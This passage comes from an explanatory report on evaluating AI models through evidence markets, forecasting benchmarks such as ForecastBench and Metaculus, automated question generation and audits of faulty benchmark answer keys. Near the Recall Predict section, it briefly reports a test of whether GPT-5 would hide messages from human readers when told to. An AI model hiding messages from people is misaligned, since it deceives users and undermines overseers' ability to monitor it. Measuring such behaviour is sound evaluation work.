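An ordinary prediction market waits for an outside event, such as an election. No such event will show which model reads contracts better. Hossain and colleagues therefore allow endogenous resolution, which means settling a market from the evidence submitted to it. The market closes when it has accepted a fixed number of questions, K. The platform calculates the share of questions each model answered correctly, θ, and draws the winner by lottery:

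P(model i wins) = exp(θᵢ/τ) / Σ exp(θⱼ/τ)

This formula is called softmax. The temperature, τ, controls how much the scores matter. At a very low temperature the model with the highest score almost always wins, and at a very high temperature all models have nearly the same chance.

A lottery settles the comparison because traders can influence the scores. Someone who has bet on B might withhold questions that A answers correctly. If the highest score always won, withholding one question could decide a close market. In the lottery, it changes each model's chances only slightly.

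Hossain and colleagues prove a limit on this influence. If a trader holds m of the K questions, withholding some of them can change that trader's beliefs about the result by at most m/(τK), summed over the models, where τ is the lottery's temperature. For a trader with 10 of 100 questions, keeping this limit to at most 0.05 requires a temperature of at least 2. With two models, the trader's estimate of each model's chance of winning can then change by at most 2.5 percentage points. But at a temperature of 2, a model that scores 0.8 wins the lottery only 55% of the time against one that scores 0.4.

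| Temperature | Chance that the better model wins | Most that a holder of 10 questions can shift it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 98% | 50 points |
| 0.5 | 69% | 10 points |
| 2 | 55% | 2.5 points |
| 41.5 | 50.2% | 0.1 points |

The last row shows roughly what the proof requires to limit how much money a trader can gain by withholding questions. With a starting β of 100 and two models, a temperature of about 41.5 is needed to guarantee that the same trader gains less than 1. At a temperature of 2, the proof only rules out gains above about 28. The limits are cautious, so a lower temperature might be enough in practice, but the proof doesn't establish that.

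A high temperature also leaves traders with little to forecast. At a temperature of 2, even a model that answers every question correctly has only a 62% chance of beating one that answers none, so the price should stay between 38% and 62%. Cutting β from 100 to 80 would then earn between 13.3 and 13.9, because the price would not reach 95:5, where the cut would earn 4.0. A trader who knew that the final scores would be 0.8 and 0.4 could expect to earn only 0.5 by moving the price from 50% to 55%.

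Nearly all the sponsor's money would then go to people who submit questions, much as in a bounty scheme. Gensyn correctly argues that a flat bounty pays as much for a poor question as for an excellent one, but a sponsor could offer a bounty that rises with the discriminative score and falls as questions accumulate. Such a bounty would be simpler than a market and would not need a lottery.

Hossain and colleagues accept that the lottery is blunt, but reply that it only determines what traders receive and that anyone comparing the models can look at the scores directly. In the example, a law firm would see that one model answered 80% of the questions correctly and the other 40%, even if the second model won the lottery. This works as long as the questions give a fair picture of both models, but raising the temperature would not correct the scores if the questions were unfair.

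Such a market can also be settled without evidence. In a 2025 design by Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, the market may end at random after any forecast, and earlier traders are paid for how well they predicted the final forecast. Traders still have an incentive to be honest, but the result depends on their opinions. An advantage of test questions is that outsiders can inspect and reuse them.

Even markets on outside events sometimes lack a clear answer and depend on human judgement. Gensyn cites a 2025 market on Polymarket, a large prediction platform, about whether Ukraine's President Zelenskyy had worn a suit. With hundreds of millions of dollars at stake, the result changed from "yes" to "no" over nine days of disputes. Holders of a digital token decided it by vote, and those with more tokens had more votes. The case doesn't show that a market settled on test questions would do better.

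### Who checks the questions

A market that pays for questions also gives people a reason to submit bad ones. When the questions decide the result, someone who gets a false answer key accepted can earn money for the question and also improve the odds of a bet. Hossain and colleagues' model judge is meant to catch such questions in the following steps:

1. The judge reads the question, its answer and the evidence already in the market. It accepts or rejects the question and gives its reasons.
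2. For a limited time, traders can challenge the decision by staking money. If several want to, the one who offers the highest stake wins the right to challenge, but stakes only the second-highest amount.
3. The challenger writes a counter-argument.
4. The judge decides again with the whole history in view.
5. If the judge changes its decision, the challenger gets the stake back and a small reward from the platform's fees. Otherwise the platform keeps the stake.

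The stake should discourage baseless challenges, because a challenger without a good argument will probably lose it. But traders who know the judge has made a mistake can expect to profit from saying so. Fees on trades pay for running the judge.

An alternative is peer prediction, which rewards people based on how their reports relate to other people's. If several people independently judge whether an answer is correct, a well-designed payment rule can make honesty their best strategy even when nobody knows the truth. This usually requires that they have nothing else to gain from their verdicts.

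Hossain and colleagues reject peer prediction because the reviewers could also be traders. A reviewer who has bet on Claude would want to approve questions that favour Claude and reject the rest. A reviewer who plans to submit questions later would want to reject everyone else's, because each accepted question lowers β and leaves less money for new ones. Freeman, Lahaie and Pennock showed in 2017 that keeping such reviewers honest generally requires larger payments and higher trading fees. The money at stake in the market could make honest reviewing very expensive.

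The staked disputes don't entirely remove these conflicts. A trader with her own questions still benefits if the judge rejects someone else's, so she may risk a stake if she expects to gain more than she could lose. The procedure still helps, because she also has to persuade the judge, which has no money in the market.

But the same model makes the first decision and judges the challenge. If it got a legal rule wrong the first time, it may repeat the mistake, and a persuasive challenger might also lead it to reverse a correct decision. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that the judge is a single point of failure, and expect better models to reduce the problem. They also argue that checking an answer is easier than producing one, which is often true of mathematical proofs but less clearly true of ambiguous contracts.

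Questions that only one model answers correctly earn the most, but they are also likely to be the hardest to judge. The judge is a leading model and may make the same mistake as the models that fail, so it might reject a valid question. Worse, it might accept a question with a wrong answer key because it and a single contestant both give that wrong answer.

When an outside event settles the market, a bad question can waste money but can't change the result. Hossain and colleagues suggest a lighter check for this case. The judge gives a probability for each outcome before and after reading a piece of evidence, and the platform pays more the further these probabilities move. A good judge should ignore evidence that is false or already known.

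### Where the incentives may fail

The proofs assume that traders already have their questions and can submit them at no cost. In reality, a litigator may have to try dozens of clauses before she finds one that separates the models. The payment for each new question also shrinks as β falls.

Suppose β equals 100/(1 + R/40), where R is the total quality of the questions so far, and each question adds 1. The first ten questions then cut β from 100 to 80, as in the earlier example. At even odds, the first question pays 1.69, the 34th pays 0.51 and the 100th pays 0.14. If writing each question takes time and effort worth 0.50, people stop after 34, so a market that needs 100 questions would never close.

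A larger starting β would solve this, but the sponsor has to estimate the cost of a question in advance. Each GPQA question cost about $240, so 100 questions at that price would cost $24,000. With two models, the starting β would have to be at least 34,600, and even that would be enough only if β fell almost to zero and no money went to forecasts.

Easy questions cause another problem, because a question that both models answer correctly earns nothing but still counts towards K if the judge accepts it. Suppose the market has accepted 30 questions, of which A alone answered 20 correctly and B alone answered the other 10. Someone who has bet on B then adds 70 easy ones. The market closes with scores of 90% for A and 80% for B, so A's lead has shrunk from 33 percentage points to 10. To prevent this, the judge would have to reject easy questions as irrelevant, or the platform would have to charge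 for submissions. Hossain and colleagues mention requiring a stake for submissions as a possible deterrent to bad evidence.

The platform also has to guess how many questions the largest contributor holds, because the right temperature depends on it. Someone with 50 of 100 questions could split them across ten accounts and look like ten contributors with 5 each. If the platform set the temperature at 1 on that basis, it would expect each contributor to shift beliefs by no more than 0.05, but the limit for the person behind the accounts would be 0.5.

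A developer who benefits from the result outside the market is harder to deal with, because the proofs account only for money earned in the market. Suppose other people submit 90 questions, of which model A answers 54 correctly and model B answers 48. B's developer then adds ten valid questions that only B answers correctly and withholds any that would favour A, which puts B ahead by 58 to 54.

The developer even earns money for the ten questions, since they separate the models so well. A high temperature limits the effect on the lottery, but it doesn't change the published scores that customers would look at. If the lead helps it win a large contract, the developer will hardly care whether it lost a little money in the market by withholding the other questions.

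There is some evidence that traders who can influence a result do so when it pays. Dai (2026) reports in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* that manipulators made large profits, mostly at the expense of small investors. Manipulation largely disappeared in contracts that lasted fifteen minutes, and Dai suggests longer contracts as a remedy. Longer contracts would not help in markets that pay for test questions, because a question counts the same whenever someone submits it. Capping the number of questions each person can submit and disclosing which traders work for which developers would help more, but both require the platform to know who its traders are.

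### What Delphi has run

Gensyn launched Delphi in December 2025 on a test network, where people traded test tokens instead of real money. Gensyn's *Introducing Delphi* described markets where people bought stakes in openly available models while the models competed on benchmarks. The first market used Gensyn's own Middleweight General Reasoning Benchmark, according to TechIntelPro's *Delphi Launches AI Model Trading Market on Gensyn Testnet* (2025). Gensyn's *What is Delphi?* explains that prices changed as new results came in, and that holders of stakes in the winning model received a reward at the end.

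These markets used Hanson's rule, but traders did not supply the test. Gensyn's *Overview of LMSR Market Design for Delphi* (2025) describes a design in which the platform sets the questions and the marking program before trading opens, and nobody can change them afterwards. Gensyn planned to let people create their own markets and earn a share of the revenue, partly to encourage new benchmarks, but this feature was still marked "coming soon" at launch.

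On 22 April 2026, Gensyn launched a considerably changed Delphi as a platform for markets on any topic. Market creators at first needed an invitation. They earn 1.5% of all trading in a market that settles successfully, which Gensyn's chief executive, Ben Fielding, described as payment for "posing a valuable and interesting question", according to The Block's *a16z crypto-backed Gensyn launches Delphi, an AI-settled information markets platform* (2026). He meant the question people bet on, such as who will win an election, not an item in a test for AI models. A creator would need $16,000 of trading to earn the price of one GPQA question.

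Gensyn reported "millions in test volume" from the first version. Those trades used test tokens, so the figure shows that people tried the system but gives little indication of whether they would risk their own money on comparisons of AI models. Delphi has since moved to Gensyn's main network, where trades involve real money.

Gensyn's accounts of Delphi don't describe any payment for a test question, and there is no sign that anyone else has run an evidence market. Another platform, Recall Predict, collects forecasts about AI models. In its June 2026 article on evidence markets, Gensyn listed what they still needed to move from research into production, including a reliable way to check evidence and an entirely new trading interface.

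Delphi has also dropped the scoring rule that evidence markets depend on. Under that rule, someone must cover the possible loss, and the December design relied on trading fees to offset it. With a maximum loss of 40,000 tokens and a 1% fee, a market would need 4 million tokens of trading to be sure of breaking even. Gensyn's *Building Delphi*, published in May 2026, says that whoever provides this money often loses it, and that this is workable for a few selected markets but not for thousands of small ones.

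Delphi now uses a form of pari-mutuel betting, in which all stakes go into a pool that the winners share. The creator can't lose more than the money they put in at the start. The pool has no separate budget to pay a litigator who submits a clause without betting. To run an evidence market, Gensyn would have to bring back a sponsor to pay for the questions or find other funding.

Sponsors may be easier to find than traders. In early 2026, sport made up about 80% of trading on Kalshi, another large prediction platform, and 39% on Polymarket, by Gensyn's own figures. Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything?* raises the possibility that only bettors use the forecasts. A law firm that needs a contract-review test has a clearer reason to pay, because it would keep the questions even if nobody bet on the result.

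Delphi already uses AI models to settle its markets, which gives some idea of how a model judge might work. Each market's creator chooses the model and writes its instructions before trading begins. Gensyn found on the test network that vague instructions were the easiest way to get a wrong result, so creators now start from templates.

If the creator picks a model that runs on another company's computers, nobody can repeat the settlement exactly. An open model run in Gensyn's own software instead produces a record that others can rerun and compare. For such a settlement, the creator retrieves the data by hand, according to Gensyn's *How AI Settlement Works*. A rerun can confirm that the model reached its answer from those data, but not that the data were right. The creator also holds a position in the market, so they may have a financial interest in what the data show.

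## Forecasting questions as tests, and forecasts about models

A market that pays for test questions needs a judge to check every answer key, but a question about the future can be marked against what happens. A test-maker can ask several models in June how likely a central bank is to cut interest rates by September, record the forecasts, and mark them in October. The answer does not yet exist when the models are trained or tested, so it cannot have contaminated their training data.

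Earlier forecasting tests used past events that happened after a model's training data ended. Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2025) point out in *ForecastBench* that such a test becomes useless once developers train models on newer text. The end date of a model's training data is often only an estimate, and later tuning can add more recent facts.

### The Brier score

Most of these tests mark each forecast with the Brier score, which Li and colleagues also used to compare whole tests:

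Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²

Here the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

Forecasters do best on average by reporting what they believe, as they do under a market scoring rule. Lower scores are better, and if an event has a 70% chance of happening, a forecast of 70% has an expected score of 0.21, compared with 0.22 for a forecast of 60%.

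Because each event either happens or doesn't, luck can easily hide the 0.01 difference between 0.21 and 0.22. The better forecaster's average lead would reach twice its standard error after about 340 independent questions of this kind.

### How ForecastBench works

ForecastBench is a continuously running forecasting test with two kinds of questions. Market questions come from the forecasting platforms Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. Dataset questions come from five regularly updated data sources, including Wikipedia, Yahoo! Finance and ACLED, a record of conflicts and protests.

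1. Every night, software collects new questions. It prefers market questions with a lot of trading, which tend to be better written, and creates dataset questions from templates. One asked whether the Philippines would have more riots in a certain 30-day period than its recent average. A language model removes poor questions.
2. Every two weeks, the software draws a sample that covers all the sources and a range of topics. The original sample had 1,000 questions, and the current one has 250 of each kind.
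3. Developers get the questions 24 hours before the deadline, which makes it impractical for people to answer them by hand. A market question requires one probability. A dataset question can require up to eight, for dates from a week to ten years ahead.
4. The software checks every night which questions have an answer and updates the scores.

Models released a year apart answer different questions, so a plain average would favour whichever model had the easier ones. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, explain the adjustment that ForecastBench has used since October 2025. For a market question, the software subtracts the market's own Brier score from the forecaster's. In this example, both events happened:

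| Market price | Forecast | Forecaster's Brier score | Market's Brier score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 0.04 | 0.01 | +0.03 |
| 40% | 50% | 0.25 | 0.36 | −0.11 |

The 50% forecast gets the better adjusted score because it improved on the market. Dataset questions have no market price, so a statistical model estimates question difficulty and forecaster skill together, much as item response theory does.

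Since March 2026, ForecastBench has published its results as a Brier Index. The software adds the average difficulty back to the adjusted score, takes the square root, subtracts the result from 1 and multiplies by 100. According to Epoch AI, 100% is a perfect score and 50% is what an uninformed guess would score. Market and dataset questions each count for half of the overall score.

### Models against superforecasters

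Superforecasters are people who have done consistently well in forecasting competitions. In July 2024, a group of them answered 200 ForecastBench questions and clearly beat the best model. By October 2025, the gap had narrowed, but the superforecasters still led with an adjusted Brier score of 0.081, compared with 0.101 for GPT-4.5, the best model. The median public forecast had fallen from second place to 22nd in a year. Bastani and colleagues extended the trend in a straight line and expected the best models to catch up with the superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

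In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system searches for recent information, combines forecasts from several models, and then has another model review their reasoning. It was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

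The p-value for the difference between Cassi and the superforecasters was 0.41, and those for the other systems were between 0.14 and 0.16. Differences of this size could easily arise by chance between equally good forecasters, but this doesn't prove that the forecasters are equally good. The comparison is also indirect, because the superforecasters' answers date from 2024 and the new systems answered different questions.

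In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment objects that superforecasters normally discuss their forecasts in teams and revise them, but worked mostly alone in 2024. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has a commercial interest in the result. But the Forecasting Research Institute accepts that the comparison becomes less reliable over time, and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

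Index values from different dates are not comparable either. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an analysis by a pseudonymous forum user, found that the superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6 between April and August 2026, although their forecasts hadn't changed. The average market question had become harder, which raised the amount the software adds back to everyone's score.

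### Metaculus's results in 2026

Metaculus (2026) launched its own continuous test, FutureEval, in February. It ranks models that all receive the same prompt, and it holds tournaments for bots, forecasting systems that developers build around one or more models. The bots compete for $175,000 a year. Metaculus compares the results with forecasts from its users and selected professional forecasters.

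In June 2026, Metaculus' *Measuring the forecasting accuracy of AI* listed Claude Opus 4.5 as the best model with a score of 19.5, followed by Gemini 3 Pro with 18.0 and GPT-5.1 with 16.1. All three developers had released newer models by then.

The bots came much closer to the professionals in 2026 than in earlier seasons. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the average score per question of a team of the ten best bots against the professionals, where zero means that they did equally well:

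| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer gap had a p-value of 0.935, so the data do not show which side was better. Wilson (2026) had reached a similar conclusion about the spring season in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*.

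Four of the ten professionals scored higher than every bot in the summer, even though with 274 bots there was a good chance of some scoring well by luck. Combining more bots didn't help, as a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

AI systems have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, a separate seasonal contest for people and bots. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that an AI won it for the first time in September 2026 and that others came second and fifth. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* compares such results to exhibition matches rather than a strict test. Its author works with Preseen, a company whose system came third in the spring cup, so his caution goes against his own interest.

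A forecaster can score better on a single question by missing relevant information. Metaculus asked whether one of its bots would finish in the top 100 of an earlier cup. The professionals saw that Metaculus's bots were in 277th and 299th place and gave this a 0.7% chance. The competing bots did not find the current ranking and gave it an 81% chance. One of Metaculus's bots did finish in the top 100.

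### Late answers and leaked ones

Nobody can score a ten-year forecast until ten years have passed, and by then the model will be long out of use. ForecastBench waits 50 days before ranking a new model, because Bastani and colleagues found that scores need about that long to become reliable. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* noted that only a fraction of the questions had answers so far, mostly short-term and dataset questions. Of the 90 market questions on which superforecasters made forecasts in July 2024, only 57 had an answer by August 2026. The rankings therefore reflect how well models forecast the next few weeks more than how well they forecast the next few years.

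Developers who don't want to wait for events to unfold can use backtesting, in which a model forecasts past events as if they hadn't happened yet. Startups use it to compare versions of their systems on the same questions. But Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, warn that information from after the forecast date can leak into these tests in many ways, which makes the results hard to trust. For example, a search tool limited to articles from before an election may return one that its publisher updated after the result. Paleka and colleagues also caution that a good backtest score may not carry over to real forecasting.

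Live tests have a smaller problem of the same kind. If an event has already happened but the platform hasn't closed the question, a model with a search tool can look up the answer.

### Related questions

A test can have many questions but only a few independent ones. A ceasefire could settle questions about hostages, aid deliveries and diplomatic visits at once, and a model that expected the ceasefire would get credit for all of them. If each pair of questions has the same correlation r, n questions are worth about as much as

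n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. With a correlation of only 0.1, a hundred questions are worth about nine. ForecastBench's dataset questions are related in an obvious way, because several forecasts can concern the same inflation rate on different dates.

Karger and colleagues also tested whether models account for how events depend on each other. For example, a record high for the US stock market has little to do with whether Spain wins the World Cup, but a lot to do with whether there is a recession. Half of the original 1,000 questions combined two events, and the model had to give the probability of both, of neither, and of each without the other.

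### Copying the market

If a market correctly gives an event a 90% chance, the expected Brier score of the market's forecast is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81, or 0.09. A model that repeats the market price has the same expected score without analysing anything.

ForecastBench's main ranking allowed this because models received the market price with the question. In the 2025 results, GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with those prices, and 26 of 122 matched them exactly. GPT-4.5 ranked first among the models on market questions, ahead of several newer ones.

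The difficulty adjustment makes copying the market price easier to assess, since a forecast equal to the price on the deadline has an adjusted score of zero. But the price forecasters see is ten days older and slightly less accurate. Dominus calculates that always submitting this older price would earn a Brier Index of 70.9. In August 2026, 204 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard scored no better than that, while the superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi 76.6.

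The basic models also seem to get most of their skill on market questions from the market price. ForecastBench's own test runs typically scored 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, which is barely better than always guessing 50%.

In a stricter test, 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than the market, and none did significantly better after a correction for testing so many at once. The adjusted scores use the market price on the deadline, which none of the entries had received, so the test was harder than Dominus suggests in describing the result as losing to the price they had been given. Cassi and the superforecasters came closest to beating the market, so they could be equally good and still add only a little to its forecast.

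A good forecaster and an accurate market should often agree, so agreement doesn't prove that a model copied the market. The superforecasters had the prices too, and some mentioned them in their explanations. Hiding the price only partly solves the problem, since a model with a search tool can find it. The Financial Times tested an AI system on US interest rate decisions, and Good Judgment reports that the system did as well as the market but relied heavily on market prices.

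### Checking forecasts before the answer is known

Some forecasts must be wrong whatever happens. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, put logically related questions to a model separately and check whether its probabilities fit together. They use ten rules, including these:

- The probabilities that an event will happen and that it won't must add up to 100%.
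- The probability of A plus the probability of B must equal the probability that both happen plus the probability that at least one does.
- The probability that A and B both happen must equal the probability of A times the probability of B given A.

To measure how serious a contradiction is, Paleka and colleagues treat the forecasts as prices under a logarithmic market scoring rule and calculate the profit that a trader could guarantee. Suppose a model gives a 50% chance that a party will win and a 60% chance that it won't. With a liquidity parameter of 1, a trader who moves these forecasts to 45% and 55% gains about 0.01 whether or not the party wins, which is the level at which a forecast fails the check. Forecasts of 89% and 1% add up to 90%, which is also ten points from 100%, but a trader could guarantee a profit of 0.057 from them because the logarithmic rule is more sensitive near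 0% and 100%.

More consistent models tended to be more accurate. On questions from forecasting platforms, a second measure of inconsistency had a correlation of 0.85 with the Brier score. On questions that a language model had written from news articles, the trading measure had a correlation of 0.49 with the Brier score. These correlations come from only 14 and 12 forecasters, respectively. Several of the forecasters used the same model with different prompts, and all the models date from 2024.

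Consistency is still a poor substitute for accuracy. A model that gives a crewed Mars landing by 2028 a 99% chance, and no landing a 1% chance, satisfies the first rule. Paleka and colleagues also adjusted a model's forecasts to remove contradictions. This improved results on the targeted rules but not on others, and it did not make the forecasts more accurate. They have published 3,000 checks on questions that will be resolved by the end of 2028. These checks can reveal contradictions before the answers are known.

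### Questions that software writes and marks

Questions generated from databases are easy to produce but repetitive, while good questions about politics or court cases take people a long time to write. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) describe a system that writes questions and later determines their answers. They work at FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasters.

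1. The system started with 2,500 texts, mostly news articles. A language model with web access read each one and proposed up to seven rough questions, 14,073 in all.
2. Another model added exact rules for deciding the answer.
3. Further models checked whether each question was worthwhile, clear and possible to settle automatically. Only questions with the top rating on all three checks passed.
4. After the software had removed duplicates, 1,499 questions remained, about one in nine.
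5. The events were due between October and December 2025. In January 2026, three copies of Gemini 3 Pro looked up each answer. They disagreed on 131 questions, which then went to Claude Opus 4.5.

An expert checked 100 of the questions by hand. Three had no valid answer, for example because a US government shutdown had stopped the collection of data. The automatic marking was wrong on four questions, giving the wrong answer to two and failing to cancel two of the invalid ones.

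From this sample, Bosse and colleagues estimate that 3.9% of the questions need cancelling (95% interval 1.1% to 8.4%) and that 4.9% of the automatic results are wrong (95% interval 1.6% to 9.8%). Metaculus has cancelled about 8% of its questions, so the system's rate may be lower, but a sample of 100 is too small to be sure. Outside forecasters who reviewed 149 of the questions rejected about 8% as ambiguous or flawed and another 17% as trivial or uninteresting.

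Checking an answer by hand took 13 minutes on average, so checking all 1,499 would have taken about 325 hours. The models had the most trouble with databases that require a search form and with obscure events that didn't happen. One question was whether the US Treasury would add at least five people or organisations linked to Venezuela to a sanctions list. Finding no such report in a web search doesn't prove that the answer is no.

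The questions did separate stronger and weaker models:

| Model | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.134 |
| GPT-5 | 0.149 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.155 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.165 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.179 |

About 29% of the events happened, so a forecaster who knew only this and always answered 29% would have scored 0.207.

Marking errors could matter when scores are this close. If 2% of questions are marked wrongly and a model was 95% confident of the correct answers to them, its score rises by 0.018, which is more than the gap between the top two models. Such errors mostly cancel out when they affect both models equally. But Gemini 3 Pro also did most of the marking, so it could have an advantage if its forecasts and marking share the same mistakes.

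### What people expected of GPT-5

Forecasts can also be about the models themselves. If everyone agrees that a new model will beat an old one at programming, testing this will probably teach people little. If they are evenly divided, or if they agree but have poor reasons, the test is more likely to change someone's mind. Evidence markets apply the same idea by paying more for questions while the odds are close to even.

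Recall, a platform for ranking AI models, collected such forecasts through a game called Recall Predict before OpenAI released GPT-5. Players predicted whether GPT-5 would beat each of 50 other models at eight skills, including programming, summarising documents and persuasion. According to Recall, 158,175 people made 7.8 million predictions, of which 65.9% were correct. Recall's *When 159,973 Humans Predicted AI's Future*, whose title gives a slightly different number of players, reports that nearly 5,000 people had contributed skills and tests.

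These figures come from the company itself, which also advertised a giveaway of its digital tokens. Players who hoped for a reward may have cared more about taking part than about being right.

Someone who always predicted a GPT-5 win would have been right about as often as the crowd, since GPT-5 won 65.8% of its matchups. This assumes that players predicted each matchup equally often. Recall also reports that 35.3% of players got every prediction right in at least one skill. But the average player made about 49 predictions, or six per skill, and with a 66% chance of being right each time, about half of such players would do this by luck.

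Players expected GPT-5 to be more deceptive than its opponent in 72% of matchups, but it was more deceptive in only 24.4%. The test measured whether a model would hide messages from human readers when told to, so a low score may mean that GPT-5 refused. Players who expected a stronger model to be better at deception may not have been predicting what the test measured.

Recall asks whether the 45,576 players who went against the majority on deception understood something others had missed. They were right in 76.6% of those predictions. But GPT-5 lost 75.6% of the deception matchups, so anyone who always predicted a GPT-5 loss would have been right almost as often.

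The deception result was useful because it contradicted a common belief. But no one could have told in advance, from the forecasts alone, that deception was the skill to test, because players were also confident about skills where they turned out to be right. For example, they correctly predicted 82.1% of the matchups on ethical conformity.

### Models that bet on other models

A model that could predict which questions other models would get wrong might help test-makers choose questions before running every model on them. Todasco (2025), in *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*, tried this with 100 mathematics and logic questions. Six models answered the questions, and three others, Grok 4, Mistral Large 2 and Qwen 3 Max, predicted whether each answer would be correct. The predictors received each question and a short description of the answering model, but not its name. They also received the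 results after every 25 questions.

In half of the runs, the predictors also bet between 1 and 100,000 units of imaginary money on each prediction. They were right 81.5% of the time with bets and 79.1% without. With only nine runs of each kind, this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.089).

The size of the bets was more informative. Predictions with bets of up to 1,000 units were right 74% of the time, while those with bets of at least 40,000 were right about 99% of the time (168 of 170). A test-maker could use bet size to decide which predictions to trust. But the predictors in the other runs gave only a yes or no, so the study doesn't show that betting works better than asking for a probability.

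It is also unclear how much the predictors knew about individual questions. Four of the six models answered at least 90% of the questions correctly, and the other two answered 22% and 38% correctly. Someone who always expected the four strong models to succeed and the two weak ones to fail would have been right 86% of the time. The predictors with bets started at 75% and passed 86% only in the last round, when they reached 87%, so they may mainly have learned which models were weak.

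To find a discriminating question, a predictor has to know that one of two similar models will fail on it. Todasco doesn't report how often the predictors got that right. For short questions with a known answer, running the models is usually easier than predicting how they will do. Predictions would be more useful for long tasks that are expensive to run.

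## Checking the questions and the finished test

When a model's answer is marked wrong, the mistake may be in the answer key. Crowdsourcing projects, contests and markets reward people for finding questions that models fail, which makes faulty questions more common. In 2025 and 2026, auditors reported errors in more than a quarter of the questions they checked in several well-known tests.

### Why errors pile up

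Suppose people submit 1,000 questions, of which 50 have a wrong answer key, and models fail 10% of the sound questions and 95% of the faulty ones. If the test-maker keeps only the questions that models fail, 95 sound questions and about 48 faulty ones remain. The share of faulty questions therefore rises from 5% of the submissions to about a third of the finished test.

The same calculation works for other numbers:

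faulty share of the test = ef / (ef + (1 − e)s)

Here e is the share of submissions that are faulty, f is the share of faulty questions that models fail, and s is the share of sound questions that they fail. With e at 5% and f at 95%, the result depends on how good the models are:

| Sound questions that models fail | Sound questions kept | Faulty questions kept | Faulty share of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
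| 50% | 475 | 48 | 9% |
| 10% | 95 | 48 | 33% |
| 2% | 19 | 48 | 71% |

Better models answer more of the sound questions correctly, so fewer of those pass the screen. They still fail nearly all the faulty ones, because a correct answer doesn't match a wrong answer key. A screening rule that worked tolerably well with last year's models can therefore produce a much worse test this year, even if contributors are just as careful.

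Human reviewers would have to catch about nine in ten of the faulty questions, without rejecting any sound ones, to bring the 33% in the middle row back down to 5%.

A model's failures on a finished test also mix real mistakes with errors in the answer key. If 5% of the answers in the key are wrong and a model answers 95% of the other questions correctly, about half of its apparent mistakes are errors in the key. Auditors can find these errors faster by starting with the model's failures, but the error rate there will be far higher than the rate for the whole test.

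### Audits of Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam used a screen of this kind, and its reviewers did not have to verify long solutions. In July 2025, FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search scientific literature, used its own agent and independent experts to check the answers to the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions against published research. According to *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025), peer-reviewed papers directly contradicted about 30% of the recorded answers and supported about 50%. The other 20% depended on interpretation.

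A contradicting paper doesn't prove the key is wrong, since papers can be wrong too. The figure covers only two fields, so the rate for mathematics or history could be quite different.

The exam's organisers revised their paper in response and ran their own check on a health-focused subset. Experts disagreed with the recorded answer on 18% of those questions, or 25% when their verdicts were counted another way. Part of the gap between the two audits may therefore come from what each counted as an error. FutureHouse released HLE Bio/Chem Gold, a smaller set of questions it had vetted, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

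Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, went through all 2,500 public questions. They work at Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models.

1. Outside experts judged whether the question, the answer and the explanation were each sound.
2. Several leading models tried each question eight times, and the team compared their answers with the key.
3. Alibaba's own experts weighed this evidence and accepted 668 questions unchanged.
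4. For questions that seemed faulty but repairable, two independent teams proposed corrections. The in-house experts chose or combined them, which gave 1,143 revised questions.
5. The other 689 questions remained uncertain. Zhai and colleagues kept them, with a note on the expertise needed to settle each one.

One faulty question was about speculative decoding, a technique in which one language model drafts text and a second accepts or rejects it. The question was how often a model accepts its own drafts if it does both jobs. The recorded answer was less than 100%, because computer chips can produce slightly different numbers for the two jobs. The revised answer is exactly 100%, because in theory the numbers are identical. An engineer could defend the first answer, so the question arguably needed clearer wording as well as a new answer.

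It would be wrong to conclude that 73% of the exam is faulty because only 668 questions passed unchanged. Some revisions changed only the explanation, which doesn't affect marking, and others repaired garbled notation. The models' scores on the text questions allow a better estimate:

| Model | Exam before | Exam after | Revised questions before | Revised questions after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
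| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

The last two columns cover only questions whose wording or answer changed. GPT-5.2 gained 38 points on these and 10 points on the whole exam. If its entire gain came from the revised questions, they make up about 26% of the text questions. The same calculation gives 26% for four other models, and 24% and 29% for the remaining two.

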